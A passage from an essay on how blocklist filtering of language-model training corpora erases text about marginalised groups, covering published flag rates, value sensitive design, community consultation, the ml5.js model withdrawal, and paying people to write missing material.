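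*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends publishing each word list with the rates at which it flags text about different groups. These rates would be more informative if they covered only harmless pages, say 1,000 about each group. People would have to agree on which pages are harmless, but a sample of that size is small enough to read. Publishing the rates wouldn't by itself restore any text, but it would give critics evidence that the word list alone can't.

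Members of the affected groups may notice losses that nobody thought to measure. Bender and colleagues recommend value sensitive design, a set of methods for identifying everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, and designing the technology to support their values. One method is to work with a panel of people with relevant personal experience. They also suggest a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what could have gone wrong. They advise doing this before the team becomes attached to its plans.

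Consultation won't always produce an answer. The two students in the 2026 audit gave conflicting reasons about advertisements for sex work, and sex workers themselves might disagree just as much. A panel can explain what different people stand to lose, but the developer still has to decide.

Klein also defends refusing to build or release a system. When the team behind ml5.js, a machine-learning library, found racist language in its sample model of word meanings, it withdrew the model, which left the whole library unusable until the team could train a replacement. A company with many paying customers would find this much harder, but it could delay a release while it repaired the corpus.

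None of these measures adds text that the corpus never had. The 2026 audit suggests consulting groups about how a corpus should represent them, then using search tools or classifiers to find more relevant text. A developer could begin with the harmless pages that its blocklist removed. It could also pay people to record or write about experiences that nobody has described online, and leave out those who decline. Synthetic text would be cheaper, but it would draw on what an existing model had learned about a neglected community, largely from outsiders.
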